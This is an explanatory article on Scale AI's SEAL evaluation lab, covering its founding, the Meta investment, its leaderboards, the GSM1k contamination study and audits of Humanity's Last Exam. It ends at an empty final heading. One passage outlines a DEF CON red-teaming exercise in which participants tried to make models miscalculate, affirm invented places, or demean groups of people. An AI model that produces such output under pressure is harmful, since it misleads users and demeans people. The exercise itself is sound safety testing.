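# Scale AI's Safety, Evaluations and Alignment Lab (SEAL): leaderboards and evaluation research

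## What is SEAL, and who has run and funded it?

SEAL, the Safety, Evaluations and Alignment Lab, is a research group inside Scale AI, a San Francisco company that sells training data to AI developers. Scale opened the lab in November 2023 to test large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and to develop better ways to test them. The lab is best known for its public rankings, the SEAL Leaderboards, and for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions built with the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit. Since March 2026 its work has continued under the name Scale Labs. Scale funds the lab, so the company's customers and owners matter to anyone who relies on the lab's results.

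The lab mostly publishes benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Once a benchmark is public, its questions or close copies of them can end up in a model's training data. This is called contamination, and the model may then answer from memory. Overfitting is the broader problem of a model doing better on a known test than on new questions of the same kind and difficulty.

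### What Scale sells

Alexandr Wang and Lucy Guo founded Scale in 2016, when Wang was 19 and had dropped out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They set out to hire many people on demand to label images and text, because a model learning to recognise pedestrians needs many pictures in which someone has already marked the pedestrians. The first big customers were self-driving car companies such as Cruise and Waymo. According to *Scale AI secures $1B funding at $14B valuation* (Goldman, 2024), Scale helped OpenAI train GPT-2 in 2019 and took on government and military clients from 2020. By May 2024, spending on generative AI accounted for 90% of its business.

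Language-model developers mostly buy human judgement from Scale. For InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT that it published in 2022, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Scale and the freelancing site Upwork. The contractors first wrote example answers to sample requests, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. They then ranked several machine-written answers to the same request from best to worst. OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, which predicts how highly a person would rate an answer, and then adjusted the language model so that its answers scored well with the reward model. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

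Scale long relied on tens of thousands of gig workers in Africa and Asia for this work, hiring them through its subsidiary Remotasks. The Washington Post reported in 2023 that the pay was low and often late; Scale replied that delays were very rare. As developers asked for harder material, the company recruited academics, lawyers, accountants and poets, often through another subsidiary, Outlier, whose job listings offered about $30 to $60 an hour. These specialists can also write test questions and grade answers, and Wang told Goldman that measuring and evaluating models would become a key part of the business within a year or two.

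That interview accompanied a $1 billion funding round that valued Scale at $14 billion, up from $7.3 billion in April 2021. Wang expected annual recurring revenue, which projects the current rate of sales over a full year, to reach $1.4 billion by the end of 2024. Verdict, citing Reuters, put actual revenue for the year at $870 million, which gives a better idea of the company's size when Meta bought into it. Verdict attributed $150 million of that, about a sixth, to Google, which shows how much Scale depended on one customer.

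### The DEF CON exercise

Scale worked on AI testing before it had a research lab for it. In August 2023 it supplied the software for a public red-teaming event at DEF CON 31, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. Red-teaming means trying to make a model misbehave to find its weaknesses. SeedAI, AI Village and Humane Intelligence ran the event with support from the White House. The models came from Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI.

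Each participant had 50 minutes at one of 156 laptops to attempt as many of 21 challenges as possible. The challenges included making a model get a calculation wrong, insist that an invented ocean or mountain range was real, or assert that some group of people was worth less than others. Independent judges awarded points for successful attempts. According to the organisers' figures in Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, 2,244 people exchanged 164,208 messages in 17,469 conversations, or about eight conversations per person and nine messages per conversation.

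These numbers measure turnout, not how safe any of the models was, and the winner's 510 points mean little outside the event. The event did show that a large crowd of mostly untrained people could attack several companies' models through one common system. The government drew that lesson too, and the White House's *Red Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (2023) called the event a prototype for later ones. Independence was already a sensitive issue. Humane Intelligence published the findings, and the passages in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* show that the co-authors included people from Cohere and Google, two of the companies whose models were tested, though they described their analysis as independent.

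### The founding of the lab

Scale announced SEAL on 8 November 2023 and hired Summer Yue to run it as Director of Safety and Standards. Yue came from Google DeepMind, where she had led RLHF research for Bard, the chatbot Google later renamed Gemini.

Scale AI made its case for the lab in *SEAL* (2023). At the time, each developer wrote its own safety guidelines, and many then paid Scale to have experts apply them. Scale considered this wasteful, because writing guidelines from scratch and applying them consistently took a lot of labour, and risky, because a company that consulted few outsiders could overlook a danger. It also argued that when several companies covered the same ground under slightly different rules, their results were inconsistent and hard for others to interpret. Scale proposed working with governments, standards bodies and developers to develop a set of broadly applicable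 tests. It would start with the hazards named in President Biden's executive order on AI, signed nine days before *SEAL* was published, including help with dangerous biological materials, cyberattacks and deceptive AI-generated content.

Four lines of research were to support this plan:

- building benchmarks, and measuring how reliable and reproducible their results are;
- using models to help with red-teaming, so that the search for weaknesses does not depend on human attackers alone;
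- training LLMs to grade other models' answers, with custom data from Scale;
- helping human raters to judge better, for instance by giving them a model's written critique of the answer in front of them.

The last two are as useful to Scale's main business, selling human feedback, as they are to safety research, because better automatic graders and better-assisted raters improve the feedback it sells.

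The plan rested partly on Scale's forecast that every business and government using an LLM would face new rules, each requiring detailed testing. In the United States that pressure eased when President Trump revoked the Biden order in January 2025, and the spread of the lab's tests then depended mainly on developers choosing to use them. To some extent they did. Liu (2026), in *Introducing Scale Labs*, wrote that leading developers had cited SEAL benchmarks in major releases and in system cards, the documents that describe a new model's abilities and risks. This is the company's own account, and a developer that cites an outside test may still use its own safety criteria, which Scale had hoped to replace when it announced the lab in its founding post. Scale also kept offering tailor-made evaluations, as it had promised customers in the same post.

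Sources differ on what SEAL stands for. An early report, McKay's *Scale AI Launches New Safety Lab to Advance AI Evaluations*, expanded the acronym as "Safety, Evaluations and Analysis Lab". Scale AI used the same wording on a product page that also advertised the leaderboards, which date from 2024. The founding post now uses "Alignment", but its web address still contains "analysis". Scale most likely changed the name some time after the launch and did not correct every page.

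### Yue's views and the link with CAIS

Yue made the scientific case for the lab in her 2024 talk *Trustworthy human evaluations for Large Language Models* at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. She argued that automated benchmarks often fail to reflect how people use models, and that developers' models had measurably overfitted the public test sets. Testing in-house to avoid these problems took a lot of human effort. Her solution was a collection of new test questions from Scale, covering instruction following, coding, mathematics, languages other than English and safety, together with a platform that would warn developers when a model seemed to have overfitted the new questions too.

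The warning feature acknowledges that new questions might not stay fresh just because Scale had written them. But Yue's talk was part of the conference's expo, where companies present their work, and it also served as a product launch. The lab later checked her claims about the problems with public benchmarks, but she was not a neutral judge of whether Scale was the right company to fix them.

The lab's closest outside partner has been CAIS, which the machine-learning researcher Dan Hendrycks directs. They worked together on WMDP, a 2024 test of knowledge that could help someone build weapons of mass destruction, and then on Humanity's Last Exam and several tests of honesty and misuse. In November 2024 Hendrycks became an adviser to Scale for a symbolic salary of one dollar. He advises xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, for the same sum and holds no shares in it. These terms remove most of the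 financial motive for favouring either company, but CAIS is still not an outside check on Scale, because its director advises the company and its researchers co-author the tests.

### The Meta deal

On 12 June 2025 Meta, which develops its own language models, announced that it was buying 49% of Scale. Fortune (2025) reported the price as $14.3 billion, while Wilson Sonsini (2025), the law firm that advised Scale, put it at $14.35 billion. Either price implies a valuation of more than $29 billion for the whole company, about twice what investors had valued it at thirteen months earlier. Meta's shares carry no voting rights. Wang left to lead a new "superintelligence" team at Meta, taking a small group of Scale employees with him, but kept his seat on Scale's board. Jason Droege became interim chief executive.

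Customers immediately asked whether a rival could now see what they were working on, since requests for training data can reveal which abilities a developer is trying to improve. Six days after the deal, Lennon and Levinson (2025) responded for Scale in *What Meta's Investment Means for Our Customers, Partners, and Contributors*. They wrote that Scale would remain independent and would not merge its operations with Meta's. Meta would have no access to Scale's internal systems or other customers' confidential information, and would face the same restrictions as any other customer. Wang would take no part in daily management and would withdraw from board business where his two roles conflicted. Lennon and Levinson did not mention SEAL or explain how the lab would rank models from Meta, which now owned nearly half of Scale.

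The assurances did not keep Scale's largest customers. Five people told Reuters that Google had planned to pay Scale about $200 million in 2025 and was now preparing to leave (*Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal*, Ada Derana, 2025). OpenAI confirmed that it was phasing Scale out too, though it is less clear that the deal was the reason. Its spokesperson told Metz (2025), in *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal*, that the wind-down had begun before Meta's purchase because OpenAI needed more specialised data than Scale could provide. Scale had met only a small fraction of OpenAI's data needs. Yet days earlier, OpenAI's finance chief had signalled that the company intended to keep working with Scale. The deal probably hastened a decline that was already under way.

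On 16 July, Scale dismissed 200 employees, about 14% of its staff, and stopped working with 500 contractors, according to Bloomberg Law's *Scale AI to Cut 14% of Staff Following Meta Investment* (2025). The cuts were in the data-labelling business, and Scale said it would hire staff to sell to companies and governments. Yue left for Meta the same month.

Scale has since moved further from data labelling. In a September 2025 interview, covered in Axios' *Scale AI's Jason Droege* (2025), Droege described a shift towards AI applications and services, with a focus on government. Francis deSouza, previously chief operating officer of Google Cloud, took over as chief executive on 10 August 2026. Dina (2026) reported in *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO* that, when he was appointed, the applications business was on course to overtake the data business within 18 months. In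 early December 2026 Scale cut dozens more jobs, this time in the team that refines and evaluates models for the leading developers. *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring* (Faisal, 2026) still listed OpenAI and Google among that team's clients, so the 2025 break with Scale may not have been complete.

Ownership has not visibly changed. Estrada (2026), in *Meta-backed Scale AI hires former Spotify CFO Paul Vogel*, reported on 1 December that Meta's non-voting 49% stake and the $29 billion valuation were still the latest confirmed figures. Wang's role, however, has grown. The assurances given in 2025 compared him to any outside director, but Scale AI (2026) quoted Wang as chairman of the board when it announced deSouza's appointment. He therefore chairs the company that runs SEAL while serving as chief AI officer of Meta, whose models SEAL tests.

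### From SEAL to Scale Labs

The lab had changed leaders before Yue left. *Julian MICHAEL* (2025), an entry dated 26 April 2025 in the Singapore Conference on AI's list of contributors, lists Michael as head of SEAL. The entry predates the Meta deal by almost seven weeks, so his appointment was not a response to it.

Bing Liu announced Scale Labs on 9 March 2026 as an expansion of SEAL's mandate, without naming a director. The programme still includes evaluation and safety, and now also covers training methods, agents (models that use tools and carry out long tasks), how AI performs inside businesses, and work with governments and national research institutes. The lab's researchers had already worked in some of these areas. They had published PlanSearch, which improves code generation by having a model write many different plans in plain language before it writes any code, and Rubrics as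 Rewards, which trains models against checklists of what a good answer should contain.

The wider remit follows the company's turn towards business and government customers, and the early output fits that turn. Liu described four recent projects. SWE Atlas tests how well agents understand, test and restructure real software. LHAW removes information from long tasks to see whether an agent notices and asks for it. VeRO gives researchers a repeatable way to evaluate successive versions of an agent, and Agentic Rubrics grades proposed bug fixes without running them. All four concern whether an agent does its job reliably, and none mainly tests for dangerous behaviour. For that, Liu pointed to FORTRESS, an older SEAL benchmark that Scale was extending for use by governments.

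## Do private test sets make model rankings more trustworthy?

A private test set is a set of questions that the evaluator does not publish, so that developers cannot train on them. This secrecy also stops outsiders from checking the questions and the marking, so readers have to trust whoever runs the test. SEAL's best evidence that the benefit outweighs this drawback comes from a study of school arithmetic.

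### The GSM1k study

In 2021 OpenAI published GSM8k, a set of about 8,500 word problems that need only basic arithmetic. It became a standard test of mathematical reasoning, and by mid-2024 the best models scored over 95%. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang, Da and colleagues at Scale, including Yue, investigated how much of that success came from memorisation. They wrote a new test, GSM1k, to be as similar to GSM8k as possible, so that a model that had memorised parts of GSM8k should do worse on the new test.

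Human annotators wrote 2,108 problems without help from any language model. Each annotator saw three GSM8k problems and wrote new ones that took a set number of steps to solve. After reviewers checked the problems, other annotators solved each one without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded any problem where the two answers differed. That left 1,419 problems, and a further audit left 1,375. The answers tended to be slightly larger numbers than those in GSM8k, which can make a problem harder for a model. The team dropped more problems until the answer sizes matched, leaving 1,205.

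To see whether people could tell the tests apart, the team showed 19 annotators sets of five problems, four from GSM8k and one from GSM1k. The annotators picked out the new problem 21.83% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Another 14 people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes. They averaged 4.07 on GSM8k and 4.36 on GSM1k, so the new test was, if anything, slightly easier. Two older models trained on data from before GSM8k also did about equally well on both tests, but they were weak at arithmetic, so a gap would be hard to detect.

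The worst-affected models scored about 8 percentage points lower on GSM1k. Almost every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new test, while the leading models of the time, including GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop. Zhang and colleagues suggested that the leading developers might have filtered their training data more carefully, or that their models might have become good enough at arithmetic that memorised answers no longer mattered. They leaned towards the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and Mistral was unlikely to have cleaned the data for its largest model alone. Overfitted models could still reason. Phi-2, for example, lost 6 points but solved more than half of the new problems.

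The team then looked for signs of memorisation. A language model assigns a probability to each piece of a text given what came before, and it tends to assign higher probabilities to text it saw in training. For each model, the team added up the logarithms of these probabilities over the GSM8k test questions and divided by the number of characters. Models that assigned the GSM8k text higher probabilities tended to have larger gaps. The abstract gives r² = 0.36 for this link, but the body of the paper gives 0.36 as the rank correlation itself, which would make the squared value only 0.13 and the link much weaker. The team also reports a Kendall's tau, another measure of rank correlation, of 0.29, which fits the body's figure better.

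Memorisation only partly explains overfitting. Math-Shepherd, one of the most overfitted models, assigned GSM8k a fairly low probability. Zhang and colleagues suspected that it had learned the reasoning behind GSM8k's answers in training without seeing the questions. Developers can also overfit a model by collecting training data that resembles a benchmark, or by releasing whichever version scores best on it.

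*Excess Separability* (2026) raises the possibility that the gap could also come from GSM1k being harder in some way that the team did not match. The timed trial and the steady performance of the leading models count against this, but results from a few dozen annotators cannot rule it out. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concludes that the GSM1k study gives reason to worry about exposure in the models it covered, but does not separate contamination from every other cause.

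The size of the effect also changed between versions of the paper. In the first version, from May 2024, Zhang and colleagues reported drops of up to 13% on 1,250 problems. They later raised the answer limit from 256 tokens (word fragments) to 1,000 because some models had run out of space before they finished reasoning. Part of the original drop may therefore have come from the lower limit.

More direct evidence of contamination has since appeared in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), which describes a test of four base models, meaning models not yet trained to be assistants. Researchers gave each model a question and let it keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out 80.1% of the GSM8K test problems word for word, with their answers, though none of them was in its input. The other three models reproduced between 0.8% and 5.1%. When the researchers gave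 no credit for the leaked problems, ERNIE's GSM8K score fell from 91 to 17. The leak means that 91 is not good evidence of ERNIE's ability, but 17 may understate it, since the model might have solved many of the leaked problems anyway.

Zhang and colleagues promised to release GSM1k under the permissive MIT licence once three unrelated open models reached 95%, or in June 2025 at the latest. An earlier deadline, in the first version of the paper, was the end of 2025. Scale released the data, and the dataset's file history on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, shows an upload in about March 2025. That suggests Scale met the June deadline, though the files may have become public later. Scale left the licence field in the dataset's information file blank.

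### The SEAL Leaderboards

Scale turned this approach into a public ranking on 29 May 2024. Scale AI's *Scale's SEAL Research Lab Launches Expert-Evaluated LLM Leaderboards* (2024) introduced tests of coding, instruction following, mathematics (using GSM1k) and languages other than English. Experts wrote the questions from scratch, and Scale used interviews and sample tasks with known answers to vet the people who rated the models' answers.

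On the leaderboards, models received a score out of 100 for mathematics and instruction following. For coding and Spanish, they received a rating based on head-to-head comparisons, similar to chess Elo ratings. In coding, each model faced every other model at least 50 times on randomly chosen prompts, according to SiliconANGLE's *Scale AI publishes its first LLM Leaderboards* (2024).

Scale published a 95% confidence interval with each score. The mathematics intervals match the standard formula for a proportion, 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of correct answers and n is 1,205. The coding ratings on Scale AI's *Leaderboards* have uneven margins, such as +33 and −30, which suggests that Scale calculated them by repeatedly resampling the comparisons.

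The intervals matter because many of the differences between scores were tiny. SiliconANGLE reported that Claude 3 Opus took "undisputed first place" in mathematics with 95.19%, ahead of GPT-4 Turbo Preview with 95.10%. The two models were one question apart on a test of 1,205 questions, and each score had a margin of error of about 1.2 points.

The marking method also affected the rankings. In the GSM1k study, a program took the last number in each response as the answer, so a model could lose marks for adding a remark at the end. Scale AI's *Math* explains that people picked out the final answers by hand for the leaderboard, which raised every score and lifted Claude 3 Opus substantially. Picking out answers by hand probably makes for a fairer test of arithmetic, but the change in scores shows that rankings can depend on the marking method even when the questions are secret.

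Testing a closed model can expose private questions to its developer, because Scale sends them through the developer's API, where the developer can log them. Scale therefore made a developer's models eligible for its leaderboards only the first time that developer encountered the prompts. It allowed exceptions for major launches where it judged the risk of overfitting to be low, and said it would grey out those entries and note the risk.

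Exceptions to the first-time rule mattered on the mathematics leaderboard, which listed versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro from April, May and August 2024 and of OpenAI's GPT-4o from May and August. Scale had begun sending GSM1k questions to closed models in April, so by August both companies had had the chance to log them. Gemini 1.5 Pro's score rose from 90.54% to 94.69% over those months. Google may simply have improved the model, but the first-time rule was meant to exclude the possibility that a gain came from prior exposure to the questions.

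Scale thought it unlikely that developers would train on logged questions, and it held back some spare GSM1k problems in case they did. The rule offers less protection on two leaderboards Scale added later, Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro (a programming test), because both include public questions that any developer can download.

### Can a seller of training data be the examiner?

Secrecy also makes the evaluator's interests more important. Bansal and Maini (2025) argued in the ICLR Blogposts article *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* that a company should not both sell training data to developers and rank their models. Such a company has a financial reason to design tests that suit its customers. Even if it doesn't do so, the people who write its training data may also judge its tests and prefer answers in the style they taught.

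They illustrated the second problem with a simulation of two data companies, Alpha and Beta, both acting in good faith. GPT-4o played Alpha's annotators and Claude 3.5 Sonnet played Beta's. The experiment had four steps:

- each company's annotator wrote answers to the same 10,000 instructions;
- the researchers trained Model A on Alpha's answers and Model B on Beta's;
- both models answered 805 new questions;
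- each annotator chose the better answer to each question.

Alpha's annotator preferred Model A 407 times and Model B 396 times, while Beta's preferred Model A 314 times and Model B 489 times. Bansal and Maini measured Alpha's "self-bias" as the difference between the two annotators' votes for Model A, divided by their sum: (407 − 314) / (407 + 314), or 12.9%. The same calculation for Beta and Model B gives 10.5%. In Elo-style ratings, Model A led by 7 points with Alpha's annotator, and Model B led by 81 with Beta's. Switching annotators moved each model's rating by about 44 points, in opposite directions.

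The experiment shows that a ranking can change with the judge even when nobody cheats. It does not show how biased either judge was, because both percentages come from the same 93-vote disagreement and there was no neutral judge. If the two models were equal, Beta accounted for nearly all the bias.

It also cannot show how large the effect is at Scale. Language models are known to favour their own writing, and a single model's preferences are more uniform than those of a large group of people. Leading developers also train on data from many sources rather than one supplier. The risk at SEAL is greatest where people judge the quality of an answer, as on the original coding and language leaderboards, and small in arithmetic, where an answer is right or wrong.

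Scale's safeguards against this kind of objection have mostly been procedural. When it launched the leaderboards, it promised to publish its methods and said it planned to have trusted outside organisations help review its work. It also published an endorsement from Hendrycks, who became its adviser six months later. Bansal and Maini wanted evaluators to disclose their financial ties to the developers they rank, and suggested internal barriers like those between departments of a financial firm.

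In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues proposed, as a compromise, keeping the questions secret but publishing what the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so. The College Board does this for the SAT, an American university admissions test. Truong and colleagues rated SEAL high on secrecy but only low to moderate on openness about design. They trusted the US government's tests of face-recognition software more, partly because the agency that runs them has no commercial stake in the results.

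Meta's stake in Scale strengthens the objection. In May 2024, Tom's Guide's *AI models are getting better at grade school math* quoted a post praising GSM1k as the work of "a trusted 3rd party who doesn't have their own LLM to promote". Since June 2025, Meta, which has its own LLMs, has owned nearly half of Scale. Before the deal, Scale sold data to several competing developers, so favouring one could have lost it business with another. Meta's interest as an owner is not balanced in this way, and it matters more if rival customers leave. None of this shows that Scale has changed a ranking to help Meta, but because the test is secret, outsiders cannot confirm that it has not.

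In June 2025, confidential documents from Scale's work for clients turned out to be publicly accessible online. This weakens the case for taking Scale's promises of secrecy on trust, though the documents were not leaderboard questions and do not show that any SEAL test leaked.

Reporting on Remotasks and Outlier has also raised doubts about the quality of their contractors' work. Such work seems to need substantial checking, since about a third of the original GSM1k problems failed either the first review or the second solve, though some of those failures may have been the solver's mistake. Careful checking can produce a good test from uneven work, but readers cannot see how careful the checking was when the test is private.

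### Do private tests stay useful for longer?

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so similarly that it can no longer separate them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues measured saturation in 60 benchmarks in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (ICML 2026). They divided the score gap between the first- and fifth-ranked models by the estimated uncertainty of that gap to get R, then calculated a saturation index, exp(−R²), which approaches 1 as the leading scores converge. By this measure, 29 of the 60 were highly saturated.

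Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between private and public benchmarks, and concluded that hiding the questions does not prevent it. However, only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the study could easily have missed a real difference. Older benchmarks and those with fewer questions tended to be more saturated, while expert-written ones held up better than others of similar age. One of the study's many co-authors works at Scale, though the finding on private benchmarks does not support the company's approach.

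Scale's private mathematics test became saturated quickly. The top five models scored between 95.10% and 96.60%, which gives a saturation index of about 0.91, in the highest category. The index depends heavily on how uncertainty is estimated. Akhtar and colleagues used the square root of the number of questions so that very large benchmarks would not dominate. With the full 1,205 questions, the index falls to about 0.03. Even then, the gap between first and fifth place is just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Scale retired the board in January 2025, about eight months after launching it.

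Even without contamination, a private test can saturate because models have mastered the task. The GSM1k study suggests that the leading models had largely mastered school arithmetic. Keeping a test private makes a high score more believable, but Scale has to keep writing harder questions for the test to stay difficult.

### SEAL Showdown

In September 2025, Scale introduced SEAL Showdown, which ranks models by users' votes instead of a fixed set of questions. Gu (2025) explained in *Introducing SEAL Showdown* that the votes come from Playground, an app that gives Outlier's contributors free access to leading models for their own everyday tasks. The app occasionally shows a contributor two responses side by side and asks which is better. Contributors can skip the question or opt out of voting. Gu told Bloomberg that participation was unpaid and that contributors saw the free access as a perk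 (*Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena*, 2025).

LMArena, the rival in that headline, grew out of Chatbot Arena, where anyone can type in a prompt, compare answers from two unnamed models and vote. The site has little information about its voters. Scale knows its contributors' country, age, education, language and profession, so it can show how preferences vary between groups. When Scale's leaderboard launched, ChatGPT led among users aged 30 to 50, while Claude and ChatGPT tied among those aged 18 to 30. Gu presented this as an improvement on leaderboards that rely on hobbyists.

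Scale's voters are not typical users either. They come from a workforce that Scale recruits to produce and judge training data, so Showdown is open to the overlap that Bansal and Maini warned about. As a partial safeguard, Gu said Scale will not sell or share data less than 60 days old that resembles the live leaderboard's. Developers could still buy older data, and people's tastes probably change little in two months.

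Truong and colleagues cite a report that Meta tested 27 versions of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena, which uses open voting, and published only the strongest result. A company that does this can benefit from lucky scores as well as real improvements. Showdown's controlled pool of voters would not prevent this unless Scale also limited how many unreleased versions a developer could test.

Scale Labs still listed Showdown in its website menu in June 2026, but this does not show that Scale was still adding models or collecting new votes.

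## What do Humanity's Last Exam and the lab's other capability tests measure?

By 2024 the leading models scored over 90% on school arithmetic and on MMLU, a widely used test of academic subjects. Scale and CAIS responded with Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a collection of questions at the limit of expert knowledge. The lab has since put more effort into tests of work that require a model to fix software, complete a freelance project or improve another AI system.

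### How CAIS and Scale built the exam

CAIS and Scale asked experts around the world to send in questions in autumn 2024. They offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone whose question made it into the exam could also become a co-author of the paper. Nearly 1,000 people contributed, most of them professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees.

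Each question in Humanity's Last Exam needed a written solution and one short, unambiguous answer that a quick web search would not turn up. One question is how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. Mathematics makes up 41% of the exam. About a quarter of the questions are multiple choice, and about 14% include an image.

Contributors first had to try their questions on several leading models. A question went forward only if the models got it wrong or, for multiple choice, did worse on average than random guessing. The version of the paper published in Nature, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), gives the numbers at each stage:

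- contributors made more than 70,000 attempts;
- about 13,000 questions defeated the models and went to human reviewers;
- about 6,000 remained as candidates after the reviewers, who had graduate degrees in the relevant fields, had helped contributors to improve them;
- 2,500 are in the final public set, after approval by the organisers or by reviewers they had trained.

The public set shrank after its release, from 3,000 questions in January 2025 (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Humanity's Last Exam*) to 2,700 in Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)*. Scale Labs used models with web search to find questions whose answers were too easy to look up, removed them and replaced some from a backup pool. CAIS and Scale also kept a private set to check whether models had overfitted the public one.

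OpenAI's o3-mini grades Humanity's Last Exam by comparing a model's final answer with the answer key. It accepts equivalent forms, such as a decimal in place of a fraction, and gives no marks for reasoning.

Models also give a confidence level from 0% to 100% with each answer. A well-calibrated model is right about half the time when its stated confidence is 50%. The usual measure of calibration error groups answers by stated confidence and finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group. It then squares the gaps, averages them weighted by group size, and takes the square root. GPT-4o answered 2.7% of questions correctly and had a calibration error of 89%, so it gave high confidence levels for nearly all of its wrong answers.

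GPT-5 later reached 25.3% accuracy with a calibration error of 50%. Calibration error can fall simply because a model gets more answers right. A model that always claimed 92% confidence would have an error of about 89% at GPT-4o's accuracy and 67% at GPT-5's. GPT-5's actual error was lower, so it was probably also less overconfident.

### How scores have risen

OpenAI's o1 had the best score on the full exam at release, 8.0%. DeepSeek R1, which could not process images, scored 8.5% on the text-only questions. Scores were low partly because the organisers had removed questions that models of the time could answer. According to the Nature paper, small changes in scores near zero are weak evidence of progress, since a model can get a few questions right by luck.

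Later gains were too large to dismiss that way. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 21.6%, and QMUL's *Søren Riis and Marc Roth are joint winners of Humanity's Last Exam* reported 38.3% for Gemini 3 Pro a year after the first version. Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 when it announced the model in November 2026.

Claude Fable 5.2 had tools, which usually means web search and code execution, so its score is not directly comparable with the early scores. The questions have also been public since January 2025, so their presence in training data may have raised the score. A model with web access could also look up the answers unless the developer blocks the pages that contain them.

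### Why the exam collected wrong answers

Keeping only the questions that models fail makes an exam harder, but it also raises the share of questions with wrong answers in the key. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions and 50 of them, or 5%, have a wrong key. If models solve 80% of the 950 sound questions, the filter removes 760 and keeps 190. On a faulty question, even a model that finds the right answer will disagree with the key, so the filter records a failure and keeps the question. All 50 faulty questions remain, and they make up about 21% of the 240 left.

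If w is the share of submissions with wrong answer keys and s is the share of sound questions that models solve, the share of wrong keys after filtering is w / (w + (1 − w)(1 − s)). This share rises as models improve. If they solved 90% of the sound questions in this example, more than a third of the surviving questions would have wrong keys.

This case is simplified. Models sometimes make the same mistake as the question's author, and the filter then removes the faulty question. Nobody knows how many real submissions had wrong answer keys. But the 80% figure is plausible, because the HLE filter stopped about 81% of attempts, though some of those were probably repeated tries at the same question.

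Human review should then catch some of the mistakes. If reviewers caught half of the wrong keys in the example and rejected nothing else, the share of wrong keys would fall from 21% to about 12%. HLE's reviewers were poorly placed to catch even half, because Phan and colleagues did not require them to verify a question's full solution if this would take more than five minutes.

### What the audits found

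FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, found errors in HLE while testing its agents on it. In July 2025 it published an audit of the text-only chemistry and biology questions, using experts and its own research tools to check the answers and solutions against published work. A discussion post, *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*, quotes the main result that peer-reviewed evidence directly conflicted with 29% (± 3.7 percentage points) of the answers.

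One question asked which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The official answer was oganesson, an artificial element of which scientists have made only five atoms. FutureHouse pointed out that oganesson is probably a solid and that published tables of the Earth's noble gases leave it out. It thought the incentive to write questions that models would fail had encouraged trick questions.

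Conflicting evidence does not prove that an answer is wrong, because published papers can be wrong too. FutureHouse also had an interest in the result, since its own agents were graded against these answers. But the exam's makers, Phan and colleagues, also found a substantial problem in their own review. They reported that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers in a sample from biology, chemistry and health, and with 15.4% across the exam. The 18% rose to 25%, close to FutureHouse's figure, when they counted a question as disputed if even one reviewer objected.

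Phan and colleagues argued that other expert-level tests show similar disagreement, and that doctors often disagree about complex health questions. That is a reasonable point about medicine, but a weak defence of an exam whose rules required a single answer that experts would accept. They also introduced HLE-Rolling, a version they can keep correcting.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam for *HLE-Verified*. The team works at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models. Outside experts checked each question and answer, several models attempted each question eight times, and Alibaba's own experts made the final decision. If a question looked repairable, two separate teams of experts proposed corrections before the final review.

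| Result | Questions | Share of HLE |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct as published | 668 | 27% |
| Revised and approved | 1,143 | 46% |
| Still uncertain | 689 | 28% |

Some revisions fixed only the written solution or the formatting, and the uncertain group includes questions that the team lacked the expertise to settle, so these numbers don't show that three quarters of HLE's answers were wrong. The change in model scores is a better guide to how many questions were faulty. Eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the revised exam, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the original wording or answer was wrong. If the whole gain came from those questions, they would make up very roughly a quarter of the exam. However, models helped with the checking, so some corrections may have moved the answer key towards answers that models tend to give.

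Some physics questions in HLE also have wrong reference answers. For *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) needed reliable questions to test whether models can spot errors in each other's reasoning. They started with 228 physics questions and kept those that had no images, required an exact answer and took several steps to solve. Of the 99 they examined closely, 16 had reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible. They reported these to the organisers of HLE, to which Yeadon himself had contributed. The sample is small, with a margin of error of about 7 points, and it may not represent the rest of the exam because of how the questions were selected.

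CAIS and Scale have since produced HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions, half testing reasoning and half testing knowledge. In October 2026, the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced HLE with HLE-Diamond in its main index. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking*, models take the test without tools and write open answers, which another model marks. HLE-Diamond should have fewer wrong answer keys, but it does not solve the contamination problem because its questions are not private.

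### What a high score on HLE shows

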